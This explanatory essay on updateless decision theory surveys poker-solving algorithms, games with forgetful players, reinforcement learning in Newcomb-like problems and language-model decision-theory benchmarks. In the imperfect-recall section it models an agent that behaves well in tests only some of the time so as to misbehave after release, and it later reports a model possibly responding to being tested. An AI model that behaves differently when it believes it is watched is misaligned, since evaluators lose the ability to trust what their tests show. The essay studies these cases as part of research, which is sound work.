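In all these trees, changing the strategy at an information set changes what happens at every node in it. The person who draws the tree stipulates this link, and Cooper and colleagues take the dependence function as given, so neither needs a logical counterfactual. An agent that must draw the tree itself faces the same difficulty as one that must draw FDT's graph. The 2014 comment on UDT describes a program with a complete description of its world that must find every computer in it running that same program. Game theory has no standard method for deciding which of those computers belong in one information set.

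Policy selection therefore isn't new, and neither is judging a strategy from the start of the game. Updateless theorists did add several things, although most of them are unfinished:

- They recommend paying Omega even when the agent is certain that it is in the losing branch and never made a plan. The work on imperfect recall supports following a plan when a player can't tell its situations apart, which is a weaker claim.
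- They use one rule for predictors, copies and forgetful agents, where earlier writers mostly treated these separately.
- They try to specify an agent that finds its own place in a description of the world, which is the aim of general UDT.
- They ask what an agent should do about the results of its own calculations. The player in a standard game tree has already finished all its arithmetic, so logical updatelessness has no counterpart there.

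## Evidence from algorithms: poker solvers and games with forgetting

Poker programs choose complete strategies on game trees far too large to draw, and the best beat the strongest human players. The programs' designers never had to define a logical counterfactual. They have also tried planning across all possible hands and reasoning from the current hand alone, so poker is a practical test of what policy selection contributes.

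### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn devised a tiny version of poker in 1950, with a deck of just a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. If she bets, the second player can match the bet (call) or give up the pot (fold). If she checks, he can check too, or he can bet, and then she must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

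The game has infinitely many equilibria. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists them using a single number, α, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | First player bets at the start | First player calls after checking | Second player bets after a check | Second player calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | α | never | 1/3 | never |
| Queen | never | 1/3 + α | never | 1/3 |
| King | 3α | always | always | always |

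Whatever α is, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

She bets the king three times as often as the jack because that ratio makes calling and folding equally good for the second player when he holds a queen. Suppose she bets the jack with probability *b* and the king with probability *k*. If he calls with a queen, he wins 2 chips from a jack and loses 2 to a king. If he folds, he loses 1. The two options are equal when 2*b* − 2*k* = −(*b* + *k*), which means *k* = 3*b*. If she bluffs less often than this, he folds every queen, so betting a king wins her nothing extra. If she bluffs more often, he calls with every queen and her bluffs lose money.

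A player who considered each card separately might always bet the king, which can't lose, and never bet the jack, which can't win a showdown. An opponent who knew this would fold every queen to a bet. The player would then lose at least 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice the equilibrium loss, however well she played her own queens. Betting one jack in three reduces the loss to 1/18.

Holding a jack gives her no reason to do this. Against an opponent who plays his equilibrium strategy, she loses one chip on average with a jack whether she bets or checks, and wins 7/6 of a chip on average with a king either way. If she considers each hand separately, every frequency of bluffing looks equally good.

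### Counterfactual regret minimisation

For years, every competitive program for Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, found its frequencies with some version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* in 2007. The program plays against itself for many rounds:

1. Both players start by choosing at random at every information set.
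2. For each information set and action, the program calculates how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there and otherwise keeping to its current strategy.
3. It multiplies the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to that information set if the player did everything possible to get there. It adds the result to a running total, called the regret for that action.
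4. In the next round, the player chooses each action in proportion to its regret, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.
5. At the end, the program averages the strategies from all the rounds, giving more weight at each information set to rounds in which the player was more likely to play its way there.

In symbols, the average regret of player *i* for not taking action *a* at information set *I*, after *T* rounds, is

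$$R_i^T(I,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\big(u_i(\sigma^t|_{I\to a}, I) - u_i(\sigma^t, I)\big)$$

Here σᵗ is the pair of strategies in round *t*, and the arrow marks the change to always taking *a* at *I*. The term *u*ᵢ is the expected payoff once play reaches *I*, and π with the subscript −*i* is the probability from step 3.

Kuhn poker illustrates the process. In the first round, everyone plays at random. Betting a jack loses 0.5 chips on average and checking it loses 1.25, because a random opponent folds half the time. So in the second round, the first player bets every jack. But the second player has learned to call with queens and kings, so each bluff now loses 2 chips, while checking would lose 1. The ratio of the regret for checking to the regret for betting is now five to three, so in the third round the first player bets 37.5% of her jacks. The frequencies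 keep swinging in later rounds, but their averages settle down.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the player's information sets, and that these regrets shrink at least as fast as 1/√*T*. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, the average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium. Their program solved a simplified hold'em game with about 1.65 trillion positions in less than 14 days on four processors. An ideal opponent within the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from it, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who always folded.

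CFR gives some hope that policy selection can be practical. The first player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions each, so she has 64 policies that don't randomise. CFR keeps 12 running totals, one for each action at each information set, instead of ranking all 64 policies. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of information sets, but the number of totals grows only linearly.

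The "counterfactual" in the name refers to the probability in step 3, which the program calculates from a tree it already has. Even if its current strategy never bets a jack, the tree contains a branch where it does, and the rules specify what follows. When the program tries a different action, it holds the opponent's strategy fixed, as a CDT agent would, and the opponent's reaction appears only in later rounds. No single calculation includes the fact that he will fold his queens if she never bluffs, but the average strategy comes to reflect it.

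### Why updated beliefs aren't enough

Full-size poker is too big to solve in detail. Programs therefore compute a rough strategy, called a blueprint, for the whole game in advance. During play, they work out a finer strategy for the part of the game they have reached, called a subgame. The obvious method, updating on everything that has happened and then finding the best strategy given the resulting beliefs, can fail. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to explain why.

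A seller sees how a fair coin landed, but a guesser does not. The seller can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. Or she can let the guesser guess how it landed, and she loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong.

If he always guesses heads, she sells when the coin lands heads and plays when it lands tails, for an average of 75 cents. If he always guesses tails, she does the reverse and averages 25 cents. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which reduces her average to zero. If selling tails were the profitable option instead, he should guess heads three quarters of the time. So his best strategy depends on what she could have earned by selling, even though he only guesses when she hasn't sold.

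Suppose the blueprint has her play three quarters of her heads and half of her tails. When she plays, the guesser calculates a 60% chance of heads, so he always guesses heads. That is his best reply if she follows the blueprint, but she can switch to playing only tails and average 75 cents. The guesser's own blueprint strategy was poor, since he sometimes gave up, but it held her to 50 cents, so updating has made him easier to exploit.

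His arithmetic is correct, but he wrongly treats her earlier choice as fixed when she makes it with his policy in mind. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe, and the standard remedy is to add an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame. For each hand the opponent might hold, she can either enter the subgame or take the amount she could have earned against the blueprint. In the coin game, these opt-out payments are nothing for heads and 50 cents for tails. If the guesser never gives up, he can keep her from earning more than these amounts by guessing heads between half and three quarters of the time, but not by always guessing heads. He therefore has to guard against tails however often he believes she plays them.

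This protection can be too cautious. A seller who plays heads gives up the 50 cents she could have had for the coin, which Brown and Sandholm call a gift. The guesser can let her earn up to 50 cents by playing heads, because she still gains nothing over selling. The limits then allow him to guess heads only a quarter of the time, which is his best strategy. If several subgames could follow the same mistake, the program has to divide the gift among them so that it isn't counted more than once.

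Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on a shortened form of hold'em. The blueprints grouped similar hands to save space. The table shows how much a perfect opponent could win per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet).

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe, from updated beliefs | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
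| Opt-out payments | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Opt-out payments based on estimates, with gifts | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

With coarse blueprints, the unsafe method did much better than the basic safe one, so ignoring hands the opponent probably doesn't hold is often harmless. But with the finest blueprint, the unsafe method made the program almost ten times easier to exploit. The method in the last row estimates what each hand would be worth if both sides played well. It gives up the strict guarantee, but its worst results were far better. Techniques from this work were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em.

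### Later programs

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) built to play against five opponents, beat elite professionals with a blueprint strategy that cost about $144 to compute. It searches only part of the way through a hand, and this raises another problem about policies. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors and looks one move ahead, assuming that its opponent will choose each option a third of the time. All three moves then look equally good, so it may play rock every time, and the opponent will learn to play paper. Pluribus avoids this by letting each player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand, so a lopsided strategy does worse.

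ReBeL, the program in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), instead evaluates "public belief states". As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains for a three-card game, the state after a check consists of the check and the probabilities of each player's possible cards. Those probabilities depend on the players' strategies. If the first player in Kuhn poker bets only her kings and a third of her jacks, then after she checks there is a 40% chance that she holds a jack and a 60% chance that she holds a queen. If she always checks, her check reveals nothing about her card. A program given only the check, or only its own card, would not have enough information to value the position.

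Keeping track of beliefs this way is practical in hold'em, where a player can have 1,326 different hands, but not in Stratego, a board game with more than 10³³ possible arrangements of hidden pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program that instead plays against itself to learn a strategy for the whole game and a model of what the opponent may be hiding. During play, it tries out moves against likely arrangements and then shifts its strategy only slightly. It beat the most successful Stratego player in history by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws, and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

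Staying close to a strategy learned over the whole game limits the damage that updated beliefs can do. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) prove such a limit in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* for a program that keeps training during play, as long as a penalty keeps pulling it towards a fixed strategy. They also reproduce the opt-out payments with a small temporary neural network, so the method no longer needs an explicit copy of the subgame. In Battleship, a program that trained during play won more than 80% of its games against one that didn't.

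Search isn't always necessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained to play a real-time strategy game using only wins and losses as feedback. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Researchers are also still improving CFR. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrites the rules for accumulating regrets and turning them into strategies.

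### How close is poker to counterfactual mugging?

These programs all choose policies, and none of their designers needed UDT to arrive at that approach. However, agents that update do unusually well in two-player zero-sum games.

Committing to a strategy first brings no advantage in a two-player zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a player in such a game can guarantee as much by announcing a randomised strategy as by waiting for the opponent to announce one. The first player in Kuhn poker could publish her betting frequencies before the deal and still lose only 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. In Chicken, which is not zero-sum, a player can win by visibly committing first.

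An equilibrium strategy is also optimal at every hand the player actually reaches. After the first player sees her jack, bluffing has the same expected value as checking, as long as her opponent plays his equilibrium strategy. By contrast, an agent that has seen Omega's coin land heads loses $100 if it pays. A CDT agent that updates on everything can therefore play an equilibrium strategy in poker and still refuse to pay Omega.

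Updating can't determine how an agent should choose between equally good actions. Kubicek and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player gets 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing if they differ. In equilibrium, each chooses heads two thirds of the time. A first player who believes this about the opponent expects 2/3 from any strategy, but an opponent could exploit most of them. Planning over policies here settles how often to choose each action, which updated beliefs leave open, but doesn't require the agent to act against those beliefs.

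Poker would come closer to counterfactual mugging if the opponent could read the player's strategy. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets every king and slightly more than a third of her jacks. The second player reads this and calls with every queen. When she holds a jack, she knows that a bluff will lose 2 chips and a check only 1. But if her policy were never to bluff, he would fold his queens and she would win less with her kings. Her bluffs therefore lose chips when she holds a jack but help her win more when she holds a king, a link of the kind Garrabrant had in mind when he brought up poker. Even then, her average loss is about 1/18 of a chip, no better than an updating player's loss in equilibrium, so the sacrifice gives her no overall advantage in this zero-sum game.

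The guarantees no longer hold when there are more players or when the players' interests partly coincide. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each seller calculates a different one, they will not end up evenly spaced. Pluribus still played well against five opponents, but that is evidence about poker rather than a general solution. Bargainers can also aim for different equilibria, so success at poker doesn't guarantee that policy selection will prevent commitment races.

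### Players that forget

Poker players remember their cards and earlier bets, and CFR relies on this. It weights each information set by the chance of reaching it if the player had tried to. When a player can pass through the same information set several times without knowing it, it isn't clear whether "trying to reach it" means reaching it once or as often as possible.

Some forgetting is harmless. Tewolde and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Libratus and Pluribus saved space by using simplified games in which players forget unimportant details. Their designers could choose what to forget so that the calculation stayed easy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, instead consider problems where forgetting is part of the task, and name three uses:

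- A team whose members can't communicate is equivalent to one player who forgets what the other members know.
- Privacy may require forgetting. People might be more willing to let an AI check whether they can give blood if it deletes the records of everyone it turns down.
- A test in simulation works only if the system can't tell the test from real use, or remember having taken it. In the 2015 emissions scandal, software in some Volkswagen cars recognised when the cars were being tested.

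In one of their simulation problems, an agent gets 10 points for behaving badly after release and 1 for behaving well. Before releasing it, the tester goes ahead with a first test with probability 4/5, and then with a second test with the same probability. Bad behaviour in a test ends the game with nothing. If the agent behaves well with probability *g* each time, its expected payoff is

$$(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2)(10 - 9g),$$

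where the first bracket is its chance of being released. The best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always behaving badly is worth 2, because the tester releases the agent untested one time in five. That plan is still stable in the CDT sense, since behaving well on a single occasion wouldn't help. The same policy governs the agent in the test and after release, and the designer stipulates this link by making the two situations indistinguishable.

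This example has only one number to choose, but finding the best plan for a forgetful player is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. A game based on a logic puzzle shows why. It starts with a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". One condition is picked at random, and the player has to give truth values for its letters one at a time, forgetting each time which condition it is and what it answered before. The player wins if the answers satisfy the condition. A player that remembered could tailor its answers to each condition, but a forgetful one has to give each letter the same value throughout, so it can be sure of winning only if some assignment satisfies every condition at once. Finding such an assignment is a classic NP-hard problem.

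In games with forgetting, even approximating the value of the best plan is hard. It is NP-hard to tell whether some plan reaches a given value, even with a promise that otherwise every plan falls short by at least a tenth of the range of payoffs. With perfect recall, a single player's best plan can be found in polynomial time. So UDT 1.1's rule, to pick the best policy, can be infeasible to carry out in games with forgetting, even though it is clear what the rule requires.

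Tewolde and colleagues compared several methods on 61 problems with up to 23 million positions. Some were simulation problems, some were randomly generated, and the rest involved finding suitable people in a network while forgetting the unsuitable ones, a bit like playing Battleship without remembering one's misses. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the best plan and can prove that it has found it. The other methods search for first-order optima, the plans that satisfy a CDT player. Gradient descent repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the expected payoff, and AMSGrad is a version that adjusts its own step sizes. Regret matching applies the rule from step 4 of CFR to the slope of the expected payoff.

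| Method | Finished, share of 61 problems | Matched the best value any method found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+ (resets negative regrets to zero) | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Individual problems show the differences in speed and quality.

| Problem | Gurobi | Gradient descent | Regret matching+ |
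|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 13,000 positions | 10.38 in 4 min 21 s | 10.38 in 0.7 s | 10.38 in 1 s |
| Simulation, 4 million | No plan found | 14.01 in 45 min | 14.01 in 7 min |
| Network search, 2.2 million | No plan found | 16.20, unfinished | 16.36 in 3 h 13 min |
| Random, 35,000 | 1.00, unfinished | 0.95 in 4 s | 0.92 in 1 s |
| Random, 42,000 | 0.69, unfinished | 0.55, unfinished | 0.65 in 6 min |

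Tewolde and colleagues report that regret matching is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. Its lead over AMSGrad is much less clear, since AMSGrad finished more problems. But they gave AMSGrad the best of 27 settings on each problem, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

The random problems show that settling for a stable plan can lower the payoff. Payoffs there never exceed 1, so Gurobi's plan for the problem with 35,000 positions was the best possible, though the solver hadn't proved it. Both faster methods found worse plans. Tewolde and colleagues also built cases where the loss is as large as it can be. In one, a player who chooses an action with probability *x* gets 16*x*²(1 − *x*)², which reaches its maximum of 1 at *x* = ½. Regret matching overshoots to *x* = 0 or 1 on its first step and stays there, with a payoff of 0, while gradient descent finds the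 best plan if it starts close enough. In another case, gradient descent gets stuck and regret matching succeeds.

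## Evidence from experiments on trained systems

Game-solving programs start from the rules, so they can calculate each policy's value. Most trained systems have only their rewards to learn from. Such a system might still learn to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, or to pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, without being given a decision theory. Whether it does depends largely on what its training method compares.

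### Learning what each action is worth

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. In one example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better because it prevents accidents. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are careful, drivers cut them off and their journeys take much longer. The daily experiment misses this delay because it varies the car's actions without giving other drivers time to respond to a new policy.

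A value-based learner has the same problem. It keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 or nothing and the open box contains 5. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability *p*, the predictor fills it with probability *p*. Taking one box is then worth 10*p* and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5, so the policy averages

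$$V(p) = p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p.$$

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But taking both boxes earns 5 more for any given value of *p*, so a learner that keeps trying both actions ends up taking both boxes and earning only 5, much like Garrabrant's exploring agent.

Bell and colleagues proved a general result using an idea from philosophy. A policy is ratifiable if none of the actions it takes could be improved on, given that the agent is following that policy. Here the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Suppose a value-based learner settled on a policy that wasn't ratifiable. If it kept exploring, its estimates would become accurate for that policy, and it would see that another action was better and start taking it. So it can't have settled. (A learner that stops exploring may go on taking one box, but only because it never finds out what taking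 both would pay.)

### When learning never settles

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one, as in Death in Damascus, where Death predicts how likely a traveller is to be in each of two cities and chooses where to wait accordingly. The only ratifiable policy there is to pick a city at random with equal chances. But a common type of learner can't settle on this policy, because the learner always takes the action that currently looks best, apart from a small and shrinking share of random choices.

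Another common type of learner, softmax, takes better-looking actions more often without ignoring the others, and favors them more strongly over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the problem where being caught in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Softmax learners reliably found this policy if their preference for better-looking actions strengthened slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem where the learner is pushed away from the only ratifiable policy, and proved that it almost surely never settles on a policy.

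A variant of rock-paper-scissors seems to have the same effect. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent does, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock is worth 0, because the opponent always plays rock too, and no policy does better. But a learner that mostly plays rock discovers that paper wins, and later that scissors beats paper. In five runs the learners kept switching between moves, staying with each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues believe the learners never settle, but haven't proved it.

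### Adjusting the whole policy

A training method can instead assign values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners usually settle on the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider. A car maker could do something similar by having its whole fleet drive carefully one year and aggressively the next. This needs no theory of logical counterfactuals, because the trainer runs each policy and sees how others respond.

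Policy-gradient methods seem close to this. They adjust a system's behaviour directly to raise its average return, meaning its total reward over an episode of training:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}\big[\text{return}(\pi, e)\big]$$

Here *D* is the distribution from which the trainer draws episodes *e*. It serves as the prior does in UDT 1.1. If half the episodes of counterfactual mugging begin with heads and half with tails, a policy of paying returns $450 on average.

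But the usual methods don't always follow this average uphill. They reinforce the actions a system took in proportion to the reward that came afterwards, which works when the environment responds only to those actions. In the Newcomb example, the true slope of the average is

$$\frac{dV}{dp} = \underbrace{10p - (10p+5)}_{-5} + \underbrace{10p + 10(1-p)}_{+10} = 5.$$

The −5 is the agent's loss from taking one box with the prediction held fixed, and the +10 is its gain from the predictor's response to the policy. A standard policy-gradient method that uses only the real choice includes the −5 but leaves out the +10, so the agent learns to take both boxes.

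The method gets the right answer if the predictor runs the system during the episode to make its prediction and the trainer reinforces the simulated choice along with the real one. The same goes for counterfactual mugging. If the trainer reinforces only what the system does after seeing heads, paying always costs $100 and the system learns to refuse. If the trainer also reinforces the simulated choice that earns $1,000 on tails, the system learns to pay. The environment and the average return of each policy are the same in both cases.

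Even a method that follows the true slope can fail to reach the best policy. In the two-button game, if training adjusts the chance of pressing green separately for each round and both chances start below one third, raising either one alone lowers the average payoff. Training therefore ends with red in both rounds, as UDT 1.0 can.

The comparison between training episodes and a prior is also limited. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy doesn't depend on how often each starting situation comes up, but Bell and colleagues point out that it can in Newcomb-like environments. Paying Omega raises the average return only if fewer than 10 in 11 episodes begin with heads. The trainer sets that share, perhaps for convenience, and it needn't match anything the system believes. The system may also have acquired a habit of paying without ever ranking policies, and the average return in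 training doesn't determine what it will do in a situation that training left out.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that plans using a model of the world may behave differently if the model includes the agent. Meulemans and colleagues study idealised agents whose models do include them. Such an agent assigns probabilities to complete "universes" that contain itself and all other agents, and updates these probabilities on what it observes, including its own actions. Its own choice is then evidence about what similar agents will choose, so its reasoning matches EDT and it can cooperate with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma.

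The paper also explains why such an agent would expect others to resemble it. Its prior gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. If the true universe is among those the agent considers, the agent's predictions become accurate. Groups of these agents then approach an equilibrium in which each agent's choices are nearly optimal given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how others' choices correlate with its own.

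Meulemans and colleagues present a theory of ideal agents, not an experiment, though they see a similarity between these agents and language models, which can also predict actions and observations together. The theory supports evidential decision theory (EDT) more than updatelessness, because its agents update on what they observe.

### Asking language models

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released multiple-choice questions that ask language models about Newcomb-like problems. Capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, have a correct answer. Attitude questions ask what the model itself would do or recommend. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favour EDT's answers over CDT's.

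The set is now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, and random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right, so they are now nearly too easy.

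Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 replicates the 2024 finding on newer models. It also reports that letting a model think for longer raises both its score and its agreement with EDT. But EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions, so the trend could equally be towards FDT. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer and CDT a different one, and it always chose the answer FDT and EDT shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT and EDT a different one, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times.

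These results provide little evidence about updatelessness itself, because in the 12 cases an agent that followed CDT and updated on everything would also have given FDT's answer. Counterfactual mugging is a better test, since agents that follow CDT or EDT both refuse to pay once the coin has landed, but Anthropic doesn't report a separate score for it. In comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong review of an earlier Claude model, people who worked on the benchmark explain that only a few questions distinguish updateless theories from EDT with updating. They tentatively plan to add more to measure updatelessness separately.

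According to the comments, Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT on 17 questions, excluding those that also measure something else. On 13 of the 17, EDT, its updateless version and FDT all give the same answer, so the model departed from all three. Updating makes a difference on only two.

### Familiar puzzles

Models' training data also includes discussions of these puzzles. Mythos 5 refused to pay in a version of XOR blackmail with a demand for $100 million and a scandal that would cost $150 million. But its answer also identified the puzzle as coming from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they favour refusing, and said "The expected answer: No." Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have been responding partly to being tested.

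*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a small test from early 2026, suggests that some models stick to a familiar answer even when the numbers change. Seven models from different companies all chose one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then cut the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010, so even an agent that ranks policies by the prior should take both. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok calculated nearly the same two values as DeepSeek but still chose one box.

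The models can't simply be copying the academic experts. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists took both boxes and 21% took one, while philosophers in general favoured two boxes by 39% to 31%. The 2026 post suggests that people who write about decision theory online may favour one box, or that the human raters who help to train models prefer cooperative-sounding answers. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, which reports an earlier test, proposed trying new problems in less familiar language. Most of DTBench's questions are original, which helps, but a model can still recognise the kind of problem.

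### Choosing a move

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play games instead of asking for their views. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, they told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and had it choose a move ten times at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time.

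| Model | Response to higher similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating by 60–80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% of games when similarity is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

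Many of the models treated similarity as the chance that the other player would make the same move. Suppose each player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2, and both currently defect. If *b* is the chance that the other player switches too, a player who switches to cooperating loses 1 point and gains 2*b* on average, so cooperating is better if *b* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium concept on this reasoning. It gives the standard Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, and the best policy for identical copies when *b* is 1.

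Some of the cooperation didn't depend on knowing how similar the players were. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available, and in other tests Gemini and Claude responded to random scores. Like the twin prisoner's dilemma, the game tests only whether a model treats its own choice and a similar player's choice as linked, not whether the model is updateless.

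### Training a model towards CDT

Further training can weaken that link. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs just described against copies of itself. The training method sampled 16 answers to the same prompt, scored each by how well its move did on average against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

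If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators score about −0.07 each and the defectors about 1.07, so training makes defection more likely. A group would average 1 if every answer cooperated and 0 if every answer defected, but the method compares answers only within a group, so it does not account for the benefit of a more cooperative policy. Similarly, a standard policy-gradient method does not account for the predictor's response in Newcomb's problem.

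After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. According to the post, companies are unlikely to train their models on exactly this game, and the effect may be much weaker in more varied settings or easy to override with other training.

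The new attitude also depended on the question's wording. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi answered yes 0 out of 20 times before training and 18 out of 20 times afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered yes, before or after training. Its written reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong made it return to the forum's usual argument for cooperating.

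## Evidence from use: who has kept the idea and who has left it

Wei Dai, who first formulated UDT, has mostly stopped working on decision theory. In September 2023 he listed seven problems that UDT raises and wrote that he was no longer sure it was on the right track. He had moved on to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Abram Demski has continued the work on UDT with a few collaborators.

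Whether researchers keep or drop an idea is weak evidence of whether it is right. People leave a topic because they are bored or the money runs out, and stay with one because they have already given it years. Only a handful of people have worked on UDT, so one person's change of mind can look like a trend. The evidence is stronger when researchers give reasons that others can check, or when someone with no stake in UDT finds a use for part of it.

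### Dai's seven problems

Several of the problems Dai raises are familiar. Nobody knows how to define logical counterfactuals, or how to be updateless about logic without making commitment races worse. Games between updateless agents are more confusing than games between CDT agents. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do, so it is unclear how they should judge whose decisions are linked to theirs.

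Another problem concerns puzzles like Sleeping Beauty. UDT treats halvers and thirders as people with different preferences, for example about whether a bet won on two wakings counts once or twice. Dai suspects this sidesteps the question, because it doesn't explain where the preferences should come from. The other two problems concern selfish values and mixed populations.

Dai did not conclude that CDT or EDT had been right. He thought FDT's developers might have interested more philosophers if they had presented this line of work as proof that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, rather than as a clear advance. He regards counterfactual mugging as an open puzzle for people, but is more confident that designers should build AIs that pay.

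A developer of infra-Bayesianism replied that the old formalisations of UDT are wrong but later work has largely supported the intuition behind UDT and many of its verdicts. Dai was not persuaded. In his experience, philosophical solutions that look close tend to uncover new problems.

### Values that refer to oneself

Most people care more about themselves than about others. A UDT agent's utility function ranks whole courses of events, so it can't favour "me" unless it contains a description of who that is. Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* compares three designs for a selfish agent:

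- The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent.
- The agent's utility depends on the state of the world, and its designer has built in a detailed description of the agent.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

An agent with a built-in description of itself has no reason to change its values, but people aren't born with one. According to Dai, agents with the other two designs refuse to pay Omega and are unstable, because they would want to modify themselves before the coin toss.

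A simpler example shows the same instability. Someone is about to copy a selfish agent, and one of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. The agent expects to find itself as either copy with equal probability. Before the copying, it values a policy of giving at ½ × 2 = 1 and a policy of taking at ½ × 1 = ½, so it hopes the chooser will give. After the copying, the chooser knows which copy it is and takes the 1 unit.

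One reader replied that selfishness needs no detailed description, because a person's goals can point to whoever has them, much as a file address refers to files on the computer that stores it. That may explain how people come to be selfish. But after the copying, the same pointer refers to a different individual in each copy, so the two copies still disagree.

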